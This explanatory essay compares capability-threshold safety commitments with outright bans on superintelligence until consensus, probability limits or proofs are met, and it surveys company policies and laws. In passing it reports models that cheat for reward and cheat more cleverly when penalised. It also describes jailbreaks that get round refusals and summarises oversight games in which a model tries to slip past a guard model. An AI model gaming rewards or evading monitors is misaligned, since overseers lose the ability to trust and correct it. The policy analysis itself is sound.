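# Capability thresholds or understanding first: two kinds of precondition for building advanced AI

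## What do the two kinds of precondition require?

Preconditions for building advanced AI are rules about what must be true before a developer may train or use a powerful system. A capability-indexed precondition requires the developer to have stronger safeguards ready as a system's abilities become more dangerous. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a system, such as guarding it against theft, filtering dangerous requests or limiting who may use it. An absolute precondition forbids building any superhuman system until a stated condition of knowledge or safety is met, such as scientists agreeing that they know how to control one. Absolute preconditions usually target superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though laws and proposals define it differently.

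Supporters of both kinds of precondition worry that safety progress takes time and that developers who move too fast will not have enough of it. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this basic case for restraint obvious in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Supporters disagree about what should hold developers back, and at what point.

### Why developers have to test for abilities

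A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, starts out as a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing and computer code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Later stages reward the model for answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as a program that runs correctly. Any skill the model has in chemistry or hacking is a by-product of getting better at prediction and at earning reward, rather than something engineers wrote in. That skill is spread over billions of weights that nobody can simply read.

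Developers can forecast roughly how much average performance will rise with more computing power, but not which tasks the next model will be able to do. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) complained that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" such systems. So developers build the model and then test it, but the tests can also miss abilities. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) points out that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it once someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation".

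A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its dispositions are what it tends to do. Training can change a disposition without removing the underlying capability. As Karnofsky described, developers in 2024 had trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users could get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, and anyone with a copy of the weights could train the refusals away altogether. Training can also produce dispositions that nobody wanted. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe models that pursue high scores, increasingly cheat to get them, and sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

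Capability-indexed rules are based on what a model can do. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) describes capability levels as a proxy for risk, with companies presuming that a model at a certain level is too dangerous unless protective measures are in place. Supporters of absolute rules care more about disposition. A system that outperforms people at nearly everything could do great harm if it tended to, so they want to know what it would tend to do and whether anyone could correct it.

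### The two rules stated exactly

Write M for a system that a developer wants to build or use. A capability-indexed rule comes with a list of capability thresholds, T₁ to Tₙ, each of them a described level of ability, and a matching list of safeguards, S₁ to Sₙ. The rule is:

> M may be trained or used if, for every threshold Tᵢ that M has crossed, safeguard Sᵢ is in place.

In Karnofsky's wording, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if Y is not ready. People in the field call this an if-then commitment and often call the threshold a tripwire. The delay clause is important because without it a developer could cross a threshold, note that the safeguard was late, and carry on.

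An absolute rule needs a class of superhuman systems, H, and a release condition, U:

> No system in H may be built unless U holds.

U can be many things. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, U is both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A permanent ban is the extreme case, where nothing counts as U.

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron, under a capability-indexed policy with two thresholds. T₁ is the ability to coach a novice through making a biological weapon. T₂ is the ability to do the work of the company's own AI researchers. Tests during training show that Heron has crossed T₁ but not T₂. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what T₁ might require. Users must be unable to get Heron's help with weapons, and thieves must be unable to get its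 weights. If both protections work, the company may sell access. If users can still get the help, the company must not deploy Heron, even internally. If the company's security is too weak, it must guard the weights as well as it can and delay further models with the same ability until security improves. The company does not yet need the safeguards for T₂.

Under an absolute rule, the company must decide whether Heron would belong to H before it trains anything. If Heron would not belong, the rule does not restrict Heron or its weapons coaching, so covering that danger requires a second rule. If Heron would belong, the company may not build it unless U holds, however good its filters and locks are.

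For all that, an absolute rule is a special case of a capability-indexed one. Take a list with a single entry. Let T₁ be "M belongs to H" and let S₁ be U. The capability-indexed rule then permits M just in case M is not superhuman or U holds, and that is the absolute rule. (The translation needs one repair. "May if" has to mean "may if and only if", since a ban withholds permission as well as granting it.)

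METR's threshold approach left room for an absolute rule from the start. METR thought that if an AI system could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed the arrival of a system that might, adequate protection could depend on major advances in the basic science of AI safety. Those advances might take a long and unpredictable time, and a company's policy could commit it to pausing indefinitely until they came. A policy based on capability thresholds can therefore include a ban at the highest threshold.

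### What still divides them

The translation preserves the logical form but leaves out a lot, including when the evidence arrives. Under a capability-indexed rule, a developer tests M to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, so M, or at least a partly trained version of it, has to exist already. Under the absolute rule, the developer has to predict whether M belongs to H before training it. If the company trains Heron and then discovers that it is superhuman, the capability-indexed rule only begins to apply at that point, but the company has already broken the absolute rule.

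There is a serious argument for relying on evidence gained by building AI. In an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A supporter of an absolute rule can agree with this, since the rule forbids superhuman systems and leaves present ones open to study. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones.

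S₁ also concerns only these filters, on this model, at this company, while U concerns the state of a science and does not mention M. A company can reach S₁ on its own by hiring people and spending money, but it cannot reach U on its own if U is a consensus of the whole field. Once U holds, it holds for every developer, so an absolute rule with nothing added would release everyone at the same time, including careless developers who have not put the new knowledge to use. A capability-indexed rule has roughly the opposite weakness, because a developer can satisfy it for one model after another without anybody learning much that would apply to the next.

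A capability-indexed rule splits the burden of proof in two. Somebody must show that a model has crossed a threshold or come close before the developer has to show that its safeguards suffice. An article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, calls this a strength, because no restrictions apply until there is evidence that they should, and until then companies need only plan and test. An absolute rule puts the whole burden on whoever wants to build. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted powerful AI developed "only once we are confident" that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable, with safety protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

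The choice between these rules can decide whether a project may continue, as a recent exchange shows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong. Anthropic could keep building despite this objection under a capability-indexed rule, as long as its safeguards matched its models. Under an absolute rule, the objection would be enough to stop a superhuman project, because a builder may not build until it has made the case for safety.

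In practice, the rules differ most when the evidence is unclear. Under a capability-indexed rule, the developer may continue if tests find no sign that a model has crossed a threshold, while under an absolute rule, the developer must wait if nobody can say whether U holds. The evidence is usually unclear. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a given model has a tripwire capability, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework conservative enough.

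Threshold designers can partly shift that default. They can set tests that are easier than the dangerous task, so that a model's failure is reassuring. They can also leave a warning margin by requiring the safeguard once tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. With a wide enough margin, a capability-indexed rule stops projects about as readily as an absolute one. But a wide margin also causes more false alarms, and METR admitted in 2023 that it could not be sure anyone would find measures that caught the early signs without constant false alarms.

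Some critics think margins are not enough. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's potential future dangers. If they are right, most of the cases that matter will be decided by the default rather than by tests. Absolute rules can also be unclear. If nobody can tell whether a planned system would belong to H, a ban on H doesn't settle whether it may be built unless the drafters have specified how to treat doubtful cases.

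### How the two lines developed

The absolute precondition is the older of the two. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible*, warned that people might be unable to control machines more capable than themselves and urged researchers to solve that problem before such machines exist. A letter that cites both books brought the idea to a wide public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published it on 22 March 2023, and it has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The institute's newsletter named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the early signatories. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

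The letter combined an absolute rule, the "only once" formula, with something closer to a ladder of thresholds, because it also required confidence to grow with the size of a system's potential effects. The pause had a minimum length in months but no condition for ending it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a later debate about pausing, recalls that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month version. Most people expected the companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause would have changed nothing.

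Preconditions based on capability thresholds took shape in autumn 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had four "AI Safety Levels", on 19 September. It was the first such policy from any company, according to AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes as perhaps its most notable part the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general idea and credited Paul Christiano with much of its intellectual content. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry, since both groups could agree to stop if dangerous abilities appeared.

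OpenAI issued its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Pistillo recounts that, at a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to write similar frameworks. In September 2024, Karnofsky published a general primer on the approach, which he called "if-then commitments", a term he credited to an earlier paper. He had worked with METR on the original idea, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

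The heads of the leading AI companies currently favor preconditions tied to capability levels. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each successive capability threshold. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for a slower pace. Common Dreams reports that he also asks for safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further.

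On the absolute side, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently, with no condition for lifting the ban, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They would separately pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a review process, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The AI Futures Project recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano, whose ideas strongly influenced the scaling policies, now thinks developers should probably slow down immediately so that the security and governance needed for a harder stop exist by the time anyone has to make one.

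## How does a commitment tied to capability thresholds work?

Before a developer can follow an if-then commitment, someone has to pick the dangerous ability, find a way to test for it, decide how early the warning should come and settle which safeguards are enough. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky worked through the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

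### From a threat to a threshold

The procedure starts with a threat. Karnofsky argues that a small group could afford to make some of these weapons, and that what stops most people is a lack of expertise. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still want to misuse it. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely, by talking and exchanging pictures. If a model could coach as well as an expert, any determined person with access to it could get that help. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis. When he wrote, researchers were still testing whether remote coaching would work, and he notes that tight control of key materials might keep the weapons out of reach anyway.

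The threshold is the ability that would make the threat real. In this example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests some specifics. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience, and "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. Without such specifics, two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

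Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, later proposed criteria for choosing thresholds. The capability should be one that could plausibly lead to harm and might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards against it should be hard enough to need advance preparation, since a developer can adopt easy ones right away. The capability should also carry a real possibility of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud may not qualify, because banks could respond to early incidents by improving their fraud detection before losses grew that large.

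Of Karnofsky's six candidate thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, one concerns persuasion and one concerns the automation of AI research. He called the list a sketch and pointed out that the companies had published their own thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them.

### Tests that can clear a model

In the ideal test, researchers would give basic equipment to a group of novices, let half of them use the model, and compare how many in each half managed to make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that are similarly difficult but harmless. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat program, learn where novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest substitute, which was also the usual one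 in 2024, is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

A question set may seem a poor guide to whether a model could coach someone through a months-long project, but it works in one direction:

> If any model with the capability would pass the test, then a model that fails the test lacks the capability.

A model that could coach a novice through the whole project should be able to answer basic questions about it. If a model can't answer them, this simple test is enough to conclude that it can't coach a novice, provided testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. Testers learn much less from a pass, because many models could answer the questions and still be useless as coaches.

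Easy tests therefore stop being useful once models pass them. For that stage, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to show this. Karnofsky thinks developers should then act on the assumption that there is a strong possibility the model has the ability.

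Testers also need a warning margin, which Karnofsky calls a buffer, because safeguards can take a long time to build.

### Safeguards, repeat tests and stopping

In Karnofsky's example, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the weapons advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

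A "red team" tests the first safeguard by trying to break it, and approves it only if every attempt fails. For the second, the research organisation RAND has published guidance on the security needed against different kinds of attacker. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would defeat both safeguards, so such a commitment could also rule out open release.

Developers have to repeat the tests because models keep improving. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. Effective compute, a rough proxy for performance, combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. For example, doubling both would be a fourfold increase.

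Anthropic's original 2023 policy had also called for a sixfold warning margin. With that margin, a model that narrowly avoided the alarm at one assessment could grow fourfold before the next and still not reach the dangerous level. In its published review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that its methods could not predict the margin confidently, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It lengthened the testing interval for post-training improvements from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed testing.

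The fourfold and six-month triggers for a full round of tests no longer apply. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, they appear only in the record of past changes. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

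The last step is to stop if the safeguards aren't ready in time. Karnofsky's example probably means pausing development at the first signs that a model is approaching the threshold, because it forbids even storing a model that crosses the threshold without the safeguards. He would let early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for cases where a rival that ignores such rules is close to building something more capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies, found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight.

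### How three companies fill in the parts

The leading companies' commitments have the same basic parts but differ in the details. The table uses Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which was current in December 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangers covered** | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
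| **First weapons threshold** | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| **Timing** | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus extra analyses | Tests before deployment, with a further threshold that applies during development | Early-warning tests before a model reaches a threshold |
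| **Response** | Maintain or improve existing protections | Safeguards before deployment at "High", and during development at "Critical" | Security and deployment measures |

How much a model helps depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best models of 2023. These baselines are fixed because a series of small steps could add up to a large danger without any single step looking significant if developers compared each model only with the one before it.

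In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model with stronger protections two days later. The stop clause halted some work temporarily, but the project continued.

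In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the "High" and "Critical" levels in November. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the site AI Lab Watch had objected that the 2025 version's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a serious gap, because a company that decides what counts as adequate can easily keep a promise to have adequate safeguards.

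Anthropic's current policy asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, rather than a fixed list of controls. Since the policy was rewritten in 2026, this standard has been a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally. Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures.

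Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, which may depend on more than any single model. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution to research. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate fits two years of growth into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

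In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because only the assessment was about a particular model, while the determination was about where the company's research is heading. They show that a developer can't always apply a threshold rule by testing one model at a time.

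OpenAI's proposal for successive industry-wide thresholds would also measure general ability. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, it would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to compare between companies than a model's skill at coaching a novice, but it does not identify a particular danger, so somebody would still have to work out which safeguards belong at each level.

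### The first large case: ASL-3

A threshold rule first took effect on a large scale in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule the ability out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could deploy or store a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed ASL-3 safeguards. The warning margin worked as designed, and Anthropic did not have to prove that the model was dangerous before strengthening its safeguards.

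The company had published its plans for these safeguards seven months earlier. To prevent misuse, it planned four layers of defence:

- controls on who could use the model, and with which restrictions;
- classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to check requests and answers as they appeared;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model would pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger one;
- rapid repairs when someone found a new jailbreak, meaning a way of talking the model out of its refusals.

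Anthropic planned to prevent theft of the weights by requiring more than one person to approve access and by planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard already exempted the company from defending against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended that exemption to other sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but the company that had to meet the standard was able to relax it days before it applied.

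The case provides little evidence about the final step of the procedure. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were ready and released the model with them, so it never had to choose between following its rule and releasing the model.

### Why design a rule this way?

Karnofsky mainly argues, as METR did in 2023, that people can accept the same commitment even if they disagree about whether dangerous models will arrive soon. Those who think they will can count on strong safeguards soon, while sceptics can expect to do little more than some testing. They may still disagree later about whether a test result is close enough to the threshold to matter, but by then they will at least have a model to examine.

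A developer also takes on the drawbacks of safeguards only when a danger seems near. Strong security and reliable filters are expensive, and filters can get in the way of legitimate work in biology or medicine.

A commitment also gives developers something to prepare for. If a company expects its models to cross a threshold in two years, it can work out how many security engineers to hire now. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's report that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. Test designers get a clear target too. Competition might even help, if companies could sell powerful models only after developing strong protections for them.

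These benefits depend on someone having identified the danger in advance. Karnofsky accepts that today's thresholds may be wrong, although he expects some safeguards, such as protecting the model weights, to help against threats nobody has thought of. He also thinks the approach is a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single threshold marks when they become serious. He doubts that voluntary commitments will hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, so he wants outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

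### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer must therefore by law keep the promises it publishes, but it still writes those promises itself and decides where the thresholds lie.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and leaves much of the content to the companies. Its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027.

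The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about thresholds. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories choose the tiers themselves, but without the requirement for an unreached tier, a company's models could already have passed all of its thresholds, leaving none to trigger further action.

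Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their own policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the California and EU rules. According to this document, the company's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In criticisms listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls it weaker than the company's main policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

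## What would have to be known before a superhuman system is built?

An absolute rule depends almost entirely on the condition for lifting it. The permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose has no such condition, but most supporters of absolute rules would eventually allow superintelligence. They have asked for four kinds of evidence first: agreement among scientists, a calculated probability, a mathematical proof, or a theory of how artificial minds come to have goals.

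| Release condition | Who would judge | What would count | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public support | The statement names nobody; Tegmark favours independent experts | Expert surveys or a formal review, plus opinion polls | Which scientists, which public, and how large a majority |
| A low probability of losing control | Experts with no stake in the company | A calculation below an agreed limit | Which model produces the number, and over what period |
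| A mathematical guarantee | A proof checker, plus people who examine the assumptions | A proof that the system meets a safety specification | Whether the specification and the description of the world are right |
| A theory of minds and goals | Probably a council led by the United States and China | Perhaps correct predictions of how new systems behave | How many predictions, and about which systems |

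People often support more than one of these preconditions. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, heads the institute behind the best-known call for consensus, proposed the probability calculation together with three students, and helped write the main paper on mathematical guarantees.

### Agreement among scientists and the public

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Early signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the Trump ally Steve Bannon (Hardin,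 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed, according to *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

The signatories don't all read the condition the same way. Russell says the statement only asks for adequate safety measures and is not a ban in the usual sense. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misaligned goals or misuse, which is a much stricter requirement. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control, which would mean the condition can never be met.

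Read literally, the words "will be done" require confidence in the developers' conduct as well as in the method. Scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that every company would use it, so a breakthrough in the laboratory would not be enough to lift the ban.

It is less clear whose consensus would count. Surveys of AI researchers are one possible measure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, 38 percent of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. That share could fall close to zero in a later survey, but the respondents would probably include company employees, and Tegmark would not let those employees decide.

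In a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, Tegmark compared the regulation he prefers to drug approval. Under his proposal, companies would measure their systems' harms and benefits and present the results to independent experts with no financial stake (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). The experts would reject any very powerful system whose maker could not show that it would stay under control. Tegmark said such a law would not need to define superintelligence.

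Ball replied that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban. A panel's approval is a different condition from the one in the statement, and it is easier to apply because a panel can vote. But a panel might approve a system that much of the field still considers unsafe.

Ball also doubted that the experts would know what to ask for. He said that aviation regulators check positive claims about a plane's parts, such as that the turbine blades meet a technical standard, rather than requiring the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. He could not see what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that the company should have to show an overall figure, like the average number of flight hours before a failure, but could choose how to reach it.

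Public support looks easier to measure. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October. In the headline result, 64 percent wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI, either for good or until there is proof that it would be safe and stay under control. Robust regulation had the support of 73 percent, and only 5 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible.

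That 64 percent combines two groups who would respond differently to such a proof. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said "never" and 34 percent said "only once it is safe". If the first group did not change their minds, more than seven in ten of everyone else would have to support building to produce a bare majority. The statement doesn't specify whether a bare majority would be "strong" buy-in, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of other countries. The pollsters were also working for the organisation that wrote the statement, so a survey by someone without a position would be better evidence.

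Ball and others criticised the statement for leaving out how a moratorium would work. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the blogger Scott Alexander and others defended the statement as a way to show that many people want a moratorium, which could motivate others to work out the details. That defence is reasonable for a petition, but a government that wanted to turn the statement into law would still have to decide who judges and by what majority.

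### A probability below an agreed limit

Tegmark's demand for an overall figure has a precedent in the first nuclear test. Before the Trinity test in July 1945, some physicists worried that its heat might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and burn the planet. Hans Bethe calculated that this was almost certainly impossible, as The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts. In a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, said he had approved the test after calculating the odds.

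In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant". Tegmark, a co-author, wants every company building superintelligence to calculate it. According to PC Gamer, he hopes that a standard calculation agreed by several companies would create political pressure to act on the result.

Sources disagree about the original number. Engels and colleagues give Compton's figure as less than 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, summarising a Guardian report, puts it at slightly less than 1 in 3 million, about ninety times smaller. Either way, the physicists had equations for the reaction they feared, so they could compare how fast burning air would release energy with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. Nobody has comparable equations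 for an AI system escaping control.

Engels and colleagues tried to make a start with games between two AI models. One model acts as a guard and the other tries to get past it. Each receives a rating for its role, as chess players do, and the guard's chance of winning depends on how many rating points, d, its opponent is ahead:

> chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The guard wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, and about 9 percent of the time when its opponent is 400 points ahead. The researchers measured how these ratings rise with a model's general ability to estimate how well a guard would do against opponents much more capable than itself.

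They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Every check must succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three checks that each succeed 90 percent of the time give only a 73 percent chance overall. For a target model 400 points above the first checker in general ability, the estimated success rate was roughly one in ten in three of the four games. In the fourth, a debate with a judge, it was about one in two, which is also how often a judge choosing at random would be right.

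These estimates are a poor basis for permission to build. They vary about fivefold depending on the game, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simple and that they had to tell the models to misbehave. Extending the curves to superintelligence adds further uncertainty. Even for the better-established curves that relate computing power to performance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such patterns are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and may break down beyond the observed range.

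Expert opinion doesn't narrow the range of risk estimates much. Tegmark put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent, according to a Guardian report preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Engels and colleagues put Amodei's estimate at 10 to 20 percent and describe that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun as negligibly small. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01 percent, but later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. These estimates are not all for exactly the same event, but a risk limit of, say, 1 percent would permit building the system under some of them and forbid it under others.

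A limit also needs a unit of time. The American standards that Engels and colleagues cite as models have one: less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core, and a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour of flight. For AI, they suggest thinking about repeated risks. If each new generation of systems carries a probability p of permanent loss of control, and a new generation arrives every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is:

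> P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each new generation carries a 1 percent risk of losing control, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 years with one generation a year, or after just under six years with one a month. A 1 percent risk could therefore be fairly cautious or very reckless, depending on how often developers take it.

Tegmark again proposes independent review as the way to decide whose model to trust. Reviewers can find arithmetic errors and unreasonable assumptions, but they can't supply a theory of how control fails. Until someone develops that theory, a company could meet a numerical limit by choosing a favourable model.

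### A proof about a description of the world

A proof would avoid some of this guesswork. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, either a formal proof that it stays within safe limits or a reliable upper bound on the chance that it does not. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark are among the authors. The guarantee has three components:

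- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a similar assurance, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run a power grid. The specification might require the chance of a large blackout to stay below one in a thousand per year. The world model would describe the power stations, the lines, the weather and customer demand. The verifier would have to show that the controller keeps the risk below the limit in every situation the world model allows. The company could use a controller whose inner workings nobody understands, because the guarantee covers only its effects on the grid.

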